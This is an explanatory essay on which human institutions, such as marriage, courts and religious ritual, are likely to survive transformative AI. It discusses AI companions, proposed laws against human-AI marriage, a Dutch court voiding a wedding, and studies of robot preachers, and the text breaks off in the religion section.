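# Which human institutions are likely to persist under transformative AI, and why

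## What institutions are and what it means for one to survive

An institution is a lasting set of shared rules and roles that defines what counts as what and who may do what. Marriage, contract, parliament and the jury trial are examples. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It makes the future of much human work uncertain, because machines may come to do every cognitive task better than people. Some practices may survive because they need a person for something other than skill, such as being physically present, taking on an obligation or being trusted by others. The main candidates are marriage, religious ritual, meeting in person, contract, legislation, courts, and the occupations that law or custom reserves for people.

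### Rules of the game, and rules that make the game

The economic historian Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". His *Institutions* (1991) includes taboos, customs and codes of conduct as well as constitutions and property rights. Organisations are the players in the game. For example, the Supreme Court of India is an organisation that carries out adjudication, an institution with judges, parties and binding rulings, and either could outlive the other.

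North traced the need for such rules to the difficulty of cooperating with strangers. People usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, in small numbers and with full knowledge of each other's record. Cooperation is hard to sustain without those conditions. Long-distance merchants at first sent a relative with the cargo. As trade grew, they came to depend on notaries, consuls and merchant courts.

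An institution can last even when an alternative does its job better. North describes the suq, the bazaar economy of North Africa and the Middle East, which has no published prices and no fully standard weights, and whose traders haggle over everything. It was still flourishing when he wrote, long after cheaper ways of trading had appeared elsewhere. So greater efficiency alone would not be enough for an AI system to displace an institution.

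In *Status functions and institutional facts*, the philosopher John Searle (2015) distinguishes rules that regulate an existing activity from constitutive rules, which bring an activity into being. "Drive on the right" regulates driving, which would go on without it. A constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C", and Y would not exist without the rule.

For a twenty-dollar bill, X is a piece of paper that the US government has printed to a certain pattern, Y is money, and C is the United States. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but the bill buys groceries only because people collectively accept that such paper has the status of money. That status carries rights and duties, so a debtor who hands over the bill has paid. A forger's copy would not be money even if no laboratory could tell it from the original, because the rule covers only paper that the government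 printed. A perfect performance by a machine could fail to count for a similar reason.

Searle wrote the 2015 paper in reply to Hindriks and Guala, who hold that constitutive rules reduce to ordinary rules of conduct, which people follow because it suits them given what everyone else does. He answers that no such pattern of behaviour can produce an obligation, since a promise binds its maker even if most other people break theirs. But he grants that promising would cease to exist if everybody broke every promise. So on either account, an institution depends on people continuing to treat it as real.

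The philosopher Barry Smith raised a different difficulty in *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange with Searle. Searle had written that a blip on a computer disk can be money. Smith replied that nobody can buy anything with the blip, which is only a record that represents money. If Smith is right, money has survived largely without the physical thing that once seemed essential to it. It is much less clear whether marriages and courts could likewise survive without the people in them.

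### Transformative AI

The definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016. It means AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A more detailed version includes AI systems that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Neither version requires a system to be conscious or have every human ability. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser later complained that most readers pictured something far too small. The industrial revolution, he noted, changed the six measures of human welfare and empowerment he charted more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

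AI in late 2026 has already passed many of the limits that older arguments relied on. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. Expecting an institution to last because machines cannot do the thinking is therefore probably a mistake.

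### Three senses of survival

Suppose a dry valley has a water assembly. Every April its forty farmers gather in a hall, argue, and vote on how many hours each farm may draw from the river. A clerk writes the hours in a ledger, and the farmers keep to them. Then the valley buys an AI system that forecasts rainfall and how much water each crop will need.

In one future the farmers still meet and vote, and the clerk still fills in the ledger, but the sluice gates open and close on the AI system's schedule and nobody reads the ledger. The assembly has survived in form, because its name and ceremonies remain, but not in function, because the AI system now shares out the water.

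Or the gates might still follow the ledger, while the farmers approve whatever the system proposes because none of them can check the forecast and the last amendment reduced the valley's harvest. The vote still settles who gets water, so both form and function are intact. But human control is gone, because people no longer make the decision in any way that affects the result.

The farmers could also sell the hall, drop the April meeting and agree on the hours among themselves by phone, treating the system's forecasts as advice they sometimes reject. The institution would then keep its function and the farmers' control but lose its form.

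In real cases, control comes in degrees, and farmers who have not refused a proposal in ten years may still be able to refuse one. An institution can also gradually lose its work while its form still looks healthy. But a prediction that courts or parliaments "will survive" is not very informative until the forecaster specifies the sense of "survive", and people who appear to disagree about it may be using the word in different senses.

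### Trust, reliance and machines

Many arguments for keeping people in a role come down to trust, a word that covers two attitudes. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people, which means counting on their good will, from merely relying on them, which may mean counting only on their habits, their fears or their interest in making a profit. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular routine to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the local shelves no longer trust the people around them, but they may have to go on buying there, relying on would-be poisoners' fear of the new security guards.

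Trust in Baier's sense leaves the truster open to harm. It also gives the trusted person discretion, within limits, because they have to judge how to look after what has been entrusted to them. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, even if he meant well.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley replaced the good will in Baier's account of trust with commitment. On her account, a person who trusts a friend to return a loan believes that the friend is committed to returning it, and counts on the friend to do so. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward adopt Hawley's account in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026). It seems to fit institutions better than Baier's, since people can trust a judge or a trading partner without thinking that either is fond of them.

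Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that they can only rely on it. He grants that people may have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks AI lacks the right kind of motive, either good will towards the user or a sense of what it owes her, and so cannot betray her. He adds that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Ryan considered only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, which is now a dated restriction. More capable systems would not undermine his argument, however, because it doesn't depend on AI being incompetent.

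Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, that robots can disappoint people but cannot betray them. They attribute to Baier the idea that betrayal requires an intention to harm, but her own text is looser and includes a simple lack of good will among the things a trusting person risks. They also report that people often respond to a robot's failures much as they respond to a breach of trust by another person. That reaction may or may not be warranted. Al, who opposes applying the notion of trust to AI, acknowledges in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that the reaction is a difficulty for the sceptics, as is the fact that people trust animals and institutions.

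Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They hold that an artefact can have obligations, which derive from what its designers made it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have commitments at all. They leave open whether an AI system could ever be a person, but they insist that claims about a system be consistent. Yoshua Bengio argues that his proposed "Scientist AI" is safe partly because it has no agency, and they think such a system could be reliable but neither honest nor dishonest. Anthropic writes about Claude as something people could trust, so it at least makes sense to ask whether Claude is honest.

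In *Beyond the algorithm*, Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) ask whether the whole network around an AI system deserves trust, rather than just the system itself. The network includes the system's developers, the professionals who use it and the legal system that governs it. If trust requires good will, the software can be reliable but not trustworthy, yet the network may still be trustworthy when the people and bodies in it act well. This is probably the most useful answer for thinking about institutions, because people seldom trust an official in isolation. They also count on her oath, the right of appeal and the possibility that someone will dismiss her. But it weakens the argument that trust will keep people in their present roles, because if trust can rest on people elsewhere in the network, the person who deals with the public may not be needed.

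### Four grounds for needing a person

A practice's constitutive rules may require a person. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, uses the example of football, where kicking the ball into the net counts as a goal. A machine on the touchline that fires a ball into the net has not scored, because only a player can score. Improving the machine doesn't weaken this requirement. It ends when the people concerned accept a different rule, whether they amend it formally or gradually stop objecting to breaches. Some rules would be harder to change than others. A football league could vote to admit robots next season, but a promise needs someone who will owe something, so a community that wanted machines to make promises would first have to settle what a machine can owe and what happens when it defaults.

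Sometimes it matters that a person does something because the act reveals their commitment. Such an act is a credible signal if it demands more than an uncommitted person would be willing to give. A widow who receives a long handwritten letter of condolence can infer that the writer gave up an evening for her. Once an AI system can produce an equally good letter in seconds, in the sender's own handwriting, she can infer much less, and friends who want to show that they care will have to do something else, such as visiting her. Scholars of religion have used the same idea to explain demanding rituals. The person's involvement no longer matters for this reason once the act becomes easy, or once there is a better way to find out who is committed, such as a full record of how someone has behaved.

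Participants may also prefer a person even where the machine gets better results. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Participants played against either a human or a bot, and the researchers told them, truly or falsely, which one they were facing. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but disclosing that they were bots removed the advantage. This game is weak evidence about priests or judges. Older experiments in the same review also show that people are polite to computers and return their favours, even when they know they are dealing with computers.

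A preference for humans looks like the least secure of the grounds. It could weaken as people get used to AI, or if the difference in price becomes large enough, though economists disagree about how much extra people will pay to deal with a human. It also protects nobody where participants cannot tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI.

Finally, the law, or sometimes custom, may reserve a role for people regardless of what machines can do. This resembles a constitutive rule, but a breach has different consequences. An unlicensed electrician who wires a house breaks the law but can still produce working wiring, whereas a spectator who kicks the ball into the net hasn't scored a goal at all. Some statutes have both effects, making an act void as well as illegal unless an authorised person performs it. A legislature can repeal a reservation, usually against the wishes of those who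 hold the role. Even without repeal, the reservation can become a formality if the authorised human signs whatever the machine has prepared.

### The substitution question

Several of these grounds usually apply at once, and they are easy to confuse. To distinguish them, it helps to ask of each practice whether the act would still count, and whether it would still serve its purpose, if an AI did the human's part equally well. Assuming equal performance rules out skill as an explanation. Whether the act still counts depends on constitutive rules and some legal reservations, while whether it serves its purpose depends more on signals and preferences, and on trust where the purpose requires it. Control needs separate treatment, because an AI system could fill a role validly and effectively while leaving people with no say.

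A banknote that machines design and print still counts as money and still buys things, and nobody minds. A condolence letter that a machine writes still counts as a letter but may not console. Promises are harder because someone has to owe what was promised. If an AI system writes "I will repay you on Friday" on a borrower's instructions, the promise counts, and the lender knows whom to pursue because the borrower owes the money. If the system makes the same promise on its own behalf, it is unclear whether anyone owes the lender anything.

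## Marriage

Marriage gives spouses rights and duties towards each other that relatives, neighbours and the state recognise. Through most of history it also organised sex, the raising of children, the support of people who could not earn a living, and alliances between families. AI companions, chatbots built for ongoing and often romantic conversation, now supply some of what people look for in a spouse. This poses two separate threats to marriage, because people might marry AI systems, or they might stop marrying because an AI companion is enough for them. Legislators can easily forbid the first, but they cannot make anyone want a human spouse.

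### What marriage used to bundle together

For a long time, people married to gain useful in-laws more than to find love, according to the historian Stephanie Coontz in Cato Unbound's *The Future of Marriage* (2008). In small early societies, marriage turned strangers into relatives, which tied together groups that might otherwise have been enemies. Debora Spar, a professor at Harvard Business School, emphasizes property more in Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is marriage worth saving?* (2026). She says that once people farmed, families wanted to pass on their land, and men wanted to know which children were theirs. Children also provided labour. In the same discussion, the psychiatrist Richard Schwartz adds that marriage kept sex from disrupting the community's other relationships and gave children a stable home. For a wife with no income, marriage was a form of insurance. Marriage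 was also a public status that settled who would inherit and who was responsible for whom.

Technology has been weakening the practical reasons to marry since the industrial revolution, as Spar argues in *Does Marriage Have a Future?* (2025). As fewer families lived off the land, inheriting it mattered less, and the idea of marrying for love spread. The contraceptive pill made sex outside marriage much less risky. Artificial insemination and later fertility treatments allowed people to have children without a spouse, and paid work allowed more women to support themselves. In the essay's conclusion, reprinted in A Learning Day's *Does marriage have a future?* (2025), Spar and Aryanna Garber expect marriage rates to keep falling, especially among people who can get sex, children and financial security in other ways. They expect some communities to hold more firmly to traditional marriage, but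 think that for most couples marriage will increasingly be about love.

Spar attributes much of the change in marriage to technology, which she told Harvard Magazine has always driven decisions about whom to marry (*Debora Spar on technology’s role in the origins of marriage and feminism*, 2019). But she also cites the fading stigma of single parenthood, which technology did not bring about alone. Marriage also retains some of its functions. She thinks it almost beyond dispute that marriage is good for children, although she adds that the parents need not be legally married. Technology has done even less to replace in-laws or a husband's legal standing at his wife's hospital bed. If love were all that held marriage together, AI companions would threaten it more than the pill did, because they imitate love.

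### Fewer marriages, more companions

The share of Americans aged 30 to 35 who had ever married fell from more than 90% in 1962 to 55% in 2025, according to *The Working-Class Marriage Decline*, a report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Part of this decline comes from people marrying later rather than never. *How our peers influence marriage rates* (McKay, 2025) reports that over fifty years the share who marry fell by about 15 percentage points among Americans with a bachelor's degree and by 30 points among some others.

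Most of the decline in marriage happened before AI companions had many users, so they can't be the main cause, but they could still speed it up. McKay describes an analysis of US Army soldiers which found that marriage rates among a soldier's peers affect whether that soldier marries. Soldiers are useful to study because they mostly don't choose their peers, whereas civilians who avoid marriage may pick like-minded friends. If AI companions kept even a few people single, some of those people's friends might stay single too.

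Nearly one in three young American men and one in four young women have chatted with a simulated partner, according to a Wheatley Institute survey that the Institute for Family Studies cites in *AI lovers are coming but we don't have to accept them*. Those figures include people who tried it once out of curiosity as well as those who talk to the same character every night. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, also found in its own data that 23% of respondents think AI could replace real-life romantic relationships, though people who think so may still hope for a human partner. Opposition to AI romance varied with income in the institute's findings.

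Researchers for a Harvard Business Review study analysed more than 12,600 uses of AI between March 2025 and February 2026, and companionship and therapy ranked first, according to *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026). A count of uses does not show how many people have an AI companion or how much they rely on it.

None of these figures shows that companions keep people from marrying. Loneliness could lead someone both to take up a chatbot and to stay single. To test whether companions themselves reduce marriage, researchers would have to follow single people for several years and compare those who adopt companions with similar people who don't. Better companions will probably draw some people away from marriage, but nobody yet knows how many. If many turn away, marriage would still exist and couples would still control their own marriages, but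 it would shape far fewer lives.

### Brad and Amer

A few people have gone further and held weddings with their companions. In *People are turning to AI chatbots for companionship*, the law professor Lori Andrews (2026) reports ceremonies around the world with chatbots, avatars and robots. American Marriage Ministries, which certifies wedding officiants, offers a guide that suggests inviting the AI to read a poem. Parham found that a platform called OpenVows sells a "certificate of commitment" for $15. US law does not recognize these unions as marriages.

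The legal scholar Inyoung Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, argues that the law should continue to refuse marriage between humans and AI companions, even if companions lose all their present faults. She supposes a companion that meets seven conditions. It keeps a single, though developing, identity throughout a human lifetime. It is devoted to one person. It is independent of its manufacturer, which maintains it but may look at its records only as far as maintenance requires. It feels emotions, including grief, but anger can never lead it to antisocial acts. It bears no malice towards its user or society, it forgets nothing, and its factual statements are never wrong. Cheong grants that many of these conditions are far beyond current technology.

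She then tells a story that makes the case for marriage as sympathetic as she can. Brad, a rich and solitary novelist in Maine, is severely depressed in his mid-forties when he pays a company called Dotori five million dollars for a companion, which names itself Amer. Over the decades Amer becomes his proofreader, secretary, lover and best friend. After his estranged brother dies, Brad adopts his three-year-old nephew, Christopher, and Amer later obtains a licence to look after the boy unsupervised. In his seventies Brad begins to forget words. He wants Amer to make his medical decisions if he cannot, and to keep caring for Christopher after his death. Then Christopher's grandparents sue for custody, and prosecutors seek access to thirty years of Amer's records. If Amer were his wife, Brad might invoke the privilege that protects spouses from testifying against each other.

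Brad's needs are fairly ordinary. Cheong notes that more than a thousand provisions of US federal law depend on marital status, and that same-sex couples fought for the right to marry partly so that they could make medical decisions for each other. She also cites the sociologist Karl Pillemer's finding that about one in four American adults was estranged from a close relative. For many people, an AI system may eventually be the best available source on what they would have wanted.

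### Would Amer qualify as a wife?

Cheong's main premise is that society supports marriage because the bond serves people outside the couple. Brad's happiness doesn't show whether his bond does. The premise seems to conflict with *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. The Court described personal choice about marriage as "inherent in the concept of individual autonomy". If choice were enough, Brad could complain that the state was overriding his choice.

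But the Court also relied on marriage's value to children and its place in the social order, and it referred to a "two-person union". Both parties must have autonomy. Amer cannot have accepted Brad's proposal unless it is a person, and even then a court would have to ask whether it was free to refuse. A being designed for exclusive devotion to its buyer probably was not. *Obergefell* therefore helps Brad less than he might hope, even if Cheong is wrong about why society supports marriage.

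Her next premise is that marriage joins two families, whose members become in-laws who share holidays and help in illness or financial trouble. Same-sex couples join families in this way too, and Cheong sees this as the decisive difference between their claim and Brad's, because Amer has no family. She considers the objection that two people without relatives may marry, and answers that they still have friends, colleagues and neighbours who will expect them to look after each other, whereas Amer takes the place of such people in Brad's life.

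This answer is only partly convincing. Two recluses can legally marry. Even in Cheong's story, Amer gives Brad some connection to other people: he passes on a request from the local library that Brad might never have seen, and helps him raise a boy who skateboards with his friends in the house's virtual-reality room. The joining of families is a good reason for a society to have marriage, but the law doesn't require it of any particular human couple, so it can't be the whole reason for excluding Brad and Amer.

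The argument from mutual vulnerability is stronger. Cheong argues that a wife's promise to stay is meaningful because she could leave. Amer can't leave, be unfaithful or grow bored, so Cheong describes such a bond as "a subscription maintained by payment". Thirty years of loyalty are not a credible signal of Amer's commitment if the design guaranteed them. Real subscribers have found that the guarantee also depends on the company. Cheong quotes a user whose AI husband of ten months rejected them after OpenAI changed the model behind it, 4o.

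However, she probably overstates the importance of being able to leave. Malta had no divorce law until 2011, and nobody doubted that Maltese couples were married. Cheong replies that a wife in a patriarchal society could still leave, though she would suffer terribly for it. Even so, those marriages were valid because both spouses had consented at the start. Amer's difficulty begins with consent, because it never had a chance to refuse.

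Marriage also imposes duties, but nobody can sue Amer for abandoning Brad or failing to support him. Brad would therefore gain the legal benefits of marriage while Amer took on none of its burdens. Cheong rejects a civil union for the same reason. She also fears that it would gradually lead to full marriage, as civil unions for same-sex couples often did. She would instead meet Brad's practical needs with powers of attorney, advance directives and modified trusts.

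Finally, she objects to the company behind the companion. In a human marriage, no outsider can rewrite one spouse's personality, but Dotori controls Amer's updates and terms of service, and it could profit from everything Brad confides. This objection is in tension with her own assumption that the companion is independent of its manufacturer. She answers that commercial incentives would work against any promise to keep the data private, and that rivals could undercut Dotori with companions funded by advertisers. This is a serious worry about the products companies are likely to offer, but it doesn't settle whether a truly independent AI could be a spouse.

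Suppose an AI system ran on hardware that nobody else controlled, paid its own bills, and could refuse a proposal or leave the marriage. Suppose it could also own property, and a court could order it to support a former spouse. It would no longer be a service that someone subscribes to, and its duties would be enforceable. A community would still have to decide what happened to the marriage if the system copied itself. The system would also have no relatives, but people without relatives can marry.

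Unlike the companion Cheong describes, such a system might prefer somebody else, and nobody could guarantee its devotion. A company selling companions has good reason to omit the freedom that could make an AI eligible as a spouse, since few customers would pay five million dollars for a partner who might soon leave.

None of the seven conditions requires a body. Cheong left out this requirement because she thinks words and stories are enough to sustain a deep bond over decades. She accepts that a bodiless companion can't bathe an elderly person or carry a child, and in the story Brad hires two neighbours as nannies. If her argument works, it excludes Amer without relying on whether a spouse must have a body.

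The law doesn't much support a bodily requirement either. In England, failure to consummate a marriage can make it voidable, but the marriage remains valid unless a court annuls it at a spouse's request, and the rule does not apply to same-sex couples. Bodies matter more to what spouses do for each other, such as nursing, and to the risk each takes that the other will fall ill or die. A robot body would let Amer do the nursing but would not oblige Amer to do it. So people who defend human marriage on the ground that machines lack bodies are relying on a difference that engineers may soon be able to remove.

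### The wedding in Zwolle

In January 2026 a Dutch court had to decide what makes a wedding legally valid. The law firm BUREN translated the judgment in *ChatGPTによって書かれた式辞に従って行われた婚姻が裁判所により取り消された事例* (2026). A man and a woman had held their wedding in Zwolle on 19 April 2025. They wanted a relaxed ceremony and asked someone they knew to act as registrar for the day. A municipal registrar also attended.

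Article 1:67 of the Dutch Civil Code requires a couple to declare, before a registrar and witnesses, that they accept each other as spouses and will faithfully fulfil all the duties that the law attaches to marriage. The friend instead asked the man whether he would stand by the woman every day from then on, so that they could laugh, grow and love each other. He asked the woman whether she chose the man again, to support, tease and hug him even in hard times. Then he pronounced them officially married and, above all, a team.

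The public prosecutor later asked the District Court of Overijssel to have the marriage certificate struck out. The couple admitted they had not made the declaration, but argued that they had believed the wedding was valid, that the mistake was not theirs and that either registrar could have corrected it on the spot. They asked the court to at least preserve the wedding date, which mattered to them.

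On 5 January 2026 the court ruled against them. It found too little basis for treating the words they had spoken as equivalent to the statutory declaration. It therefore held that no marriage had ever existed, although many newspapers reported an annulment. The court was sympathetic to the couple's attachment to the date, but said it "cannot disregard what is laid down in the law" (translation from DutchNews, *Dutch couple are “not married” due to ChatGPT speech fail*, 2026).

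According to the judgment, the friend used ChatGPT to write the speech. *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the couple deny this and say he wrote it himself and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. They also say that a guest asked the municipal registrar after the ceremony whether the couple should repeat their vows when they cut the cake, and that the registrar said everything was fine. An official found the error by listening to a recording. The couple have since married again.

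If their account is right, the friend's mistake was to rely on ChatGPT for legal advice rather than for a speech. That would not change the legal result, because the court's reasoning did not depend on who or what wrote the words. A speech by ChatGPT could have succeeded if it had included the declaration.

The case illustrates a constitutive rule. The couple and the registrars all treated the ceremony as a wedding, but it did not create a marriage because it had not followed the general rule in the code. Searle holds that institutions depend on collective acceptance, and here the relevant acceptance was of that rule. The rule requires two parties who take on duties, so a machine that can't owe anything would not be bound by the declaration even if it recited it perfectly.

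### Marrying from a distance

The couple in Zwolle were in the same room as their witnesses and two registrars, but their marriage was still invalid. Other couples have validly married while far apart. Napoleon was in France when he married Marie Louise of Austria in Vienna in 1810, and her uncle stood in for him. Montana still allows both partners to send stand-ins if either partner lives in the state or is on active military duty. The Dutch code also lets the justice minister permit a wedding by proxy for weighty reasons.

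Video calls have made distance even less of an obstacle to marrying. New York temporarily allowed weddings by video call during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Utah County offered them to couples anywhere in the world. Israel has no civil marriage, so some Israelis used the Utah service. In 2023, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the state must register their marriages.

Being physically present together is therefore a common requirement for a wedding, but not an essential one. It makes it easier for a registrar to check who the parties are and whether they consent. On a video call, someone off camera may be threatening the bride, and an impostor can use AI-generated video to show a convincing face. States could respond by requiring presence again or by finding better ways to verify identity and consent. Religious communities may also want the couple present because they regard the wedding as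 a sacred act.

A machine could take over the role of proxy at a wedding much more easily than the role of spouse. Even a proxy wedding marries two people. Archduke Charles spoke for Napoleon at the ceremony in Vienna, but Napoleon became the husband. An AI system could in principle act as proxy if the law allowed it, much as it can write a promise on a borrower's instructions.

### Laws against marrying machines

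Human-AI marriages have no legal force anywhere in the United States, but some legislators want to make sure courts never recognise them. Parham counts 23 state bills since 2022 on what rights AI systems could hold. Some explicitly address marriage, while others exclude AI systems from it indirectly by denying that they can be legal persons.

| State | What the measure does | Position in early December 2026 |
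|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies legal personhood to AI, along with things such as animals and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies legal personhood to AI in a similar list | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies legal personhood to AI in a similar list | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
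| Ohio | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from personhood, marriage, property and company office | Not passed, and unlikely to pass this year |
| Missouri | Would have declared AI non-sentient and denied it the rights of a spouse or domestic partner | Rejected in a House committee in May 2026; sponsor plans a new bill |

Tennessee's bill passed the two chambers by 93 votes to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Ohio's bill is more explicit about marriage. Under it, an AI system could not marry a human or another AI system, and any attempt to grant it spousal status would be void, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill was still in committee as of the Ohio House of Representatives' record, *House Bill 469*. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that legislators would probably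 miss their December deadline for AI rules. Missouri's bill passed the state Senate, but business groups argued that it would hold back innovation.

Supporters have several motives. Missouri's sponsor, Senator Joe Nicola, believes in "biblical marriage" between a man and a woman and says that human rights come from God. The Tennessee sponsors also pointed to robot chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The idea also has support outside the Republican Party. A Democratic legislator in Kentucky has proposed a law under which AI could neither count as a person nor shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

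Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, argues that such laws settle the question too early. He writes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, that none has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He proposes that the laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a scientific body such as the National Academies trigger a review.

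Rost's criticism is strongest against bills that declare AI nonsentient, because a legislature can't make a claim about consciousness true by voting for it. It is weaker against a rule about who may marry, which legislators can repeal, although Rost is right that they may never do so without a deadline. Legal personhood also doesn't depend on feelings. A company is a legal person and can own property, but it can't marry. So a state could reserve marriage for humans without taking a position on whether machines are conscious.

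Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, would rather consider one right at a time. He told Parham that asking whom a right would help or hurt gives different answers for contracts or bank accounts than for marriage. That approach would suit Cheong's proposals better than a blanket rule. Cheong suggests a power of attorney as an alternative to marriage, but if the law says that an AI system is never a "person", someone like Brad may be unable to name his companion in one.

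Laws about personhood don't address people losing interest in marriage. Twelve states have passed separate laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). These mostly require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, protect minors and have a plan for users in crisis. Adults who know they are talking to an AI remain free to choose it over a husband or wife.

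## Religious ritual and the clergy

Religious communities need clergy to conduct weddings, answer questions about scripture and advise people on how to live. Clergy also give others a reason to take the faith seriously by keeping its demands themselves. Some perform acts that would not count if anyone else performed them, such as consecrating bread and wine at Mass. AI can already do much of the advising. Whether it could do the rest depends partly on what worshippers believe about machines and partly on religious law.

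### Asking a machine instead of a pastor

In a November 2025 poll of 1,514 US adults by the polling firm Barna, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed, according to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). Agreement was higher among younger adults, at 39% for Gen Z and 44% for Millennials, although Christianity Daily gave 40% for Millennials from the same poll. Nearly half of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, compared with 12% of the 442 Protestant pastors Barna surveyed in December 2025.

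Barna also found that 83% of practising Christians were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture, 72% about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 65% about it beginning to act as a replacement for God. Pastors were more concerned about misinterpretation of scripture (94%) but less concerned about AI replacing spiritual leaders (63%), perhaps because they know how much of their work involves things other than giving advice.

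The 30% who agreed do not necessarily trust AI, because someone who thinks little of pastors could call the two equally trustworthy without trusting either. Among non-Christians, 27% agreed. Barna also found that only about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month, and that they used it far more for everyday tasks.

Religious people don't seem more reluctant than others to ask AI about right and wrong. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025. Those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with moderate correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Most of the link reflected a general habit of seeking advice, since more religious respondents also consulted other secular sources more often. In the second round, the link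 was stronger among people with easier access to other advisers, so AI was probably not just a substitute for advisers they lacked. The surveys can't show that religion causes people to ask chatbots for moral advice.

Church authorities have been warier. Zheng and colleagues mention warnings from the Vatican and from Pope Leo XIV. They also mention that the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" and, after a public backlash, removed its clerical title within two days. The character then answered questions as a layman. Its makers evidently decided that a machine could explain Catholic teaching as long as it did not pose as a priest.

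People often want more than information from advice, so it can matter who gives it. Daniel Bogard, a rabbi who teaches other rabbis to use AI, says in KBIA's *Clergy grapple with the ethics of using AI to write sermons* (2025) that arguing with AI over a text helps him understand the text better than he would alone. But Jews traditionally study the Talmud by debating it with a partner, and he thinks the real point is to understand the partner and oneself. Privacy, however, can favor AI. One participant in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) expected to tell an AI prayer assistant things she would find hard to tell other people. Another worried that debating with the assistant could place it between the user and God.

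Clergy also learn from the questions people bring them. A man who asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife may get good advice, but nobody from his church will know to call on him the next week. Some religious bodies have designed their machines with this in mind. The robots at the Grand Mosque in Mecca recite the Quran, but they also show visitors the clerics' schedules and connect them to Islamic scholars by video, according to The Conversation's *AI won't be replacing your priest, minister, rabbi or imam*. A company selling a general chatbot has less reason to send its users to an imam. Giving advice is therefore the part of their work that clergy are most likely to lose, and they would lose some of their knowledge of their congregations with it.

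### Practising what they preach

A stranger who says that some blue mushrooms are safe gives her listeners much better reason to believe her if she eats one. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls such credible signals of belief "credibility-enhancing displays". Fasting, giving away money and priestly celibacy can work in the same way. On Henrich's theory, people learn a religion partly by watching what its adherents give up for it.

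The anthropologist Richard Sosis and his colleague Eric Bressler tested whether demanding such signals from members helps a group last. They counted the sacrifices that 83 nineteenth-century American communes required, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private possessions. The more demanding religious communes lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of sacrifices made no clear difference, so sacrifice alone does not hold a group together. Thriving religious communes may also have found it easier to demand a lot, so their demands may have been partly a result of their success.

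A machine has trouble showing commitment through sacrifice. A robot gives up nothing by fasting, because it does not need food. An AI system with something to lose might in principle show commitment by risking it, but onlookers would have to believe that it minded the loss.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) looked for this weakness in three studies, reported in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. The first took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, gives a 25-minute sermon. Over six weeks the researchers surveyed people leaving either Mindar's hall or a neighbouring building where a human preached. They excluded 24 people who had come specially to see the robot, which left 398. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could donate any part of it to the temple. Donations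 came from 68% of those who had heard Mindar and 80% of those who had heard the human. The share who gave everything did not differ significantly between the two groups.

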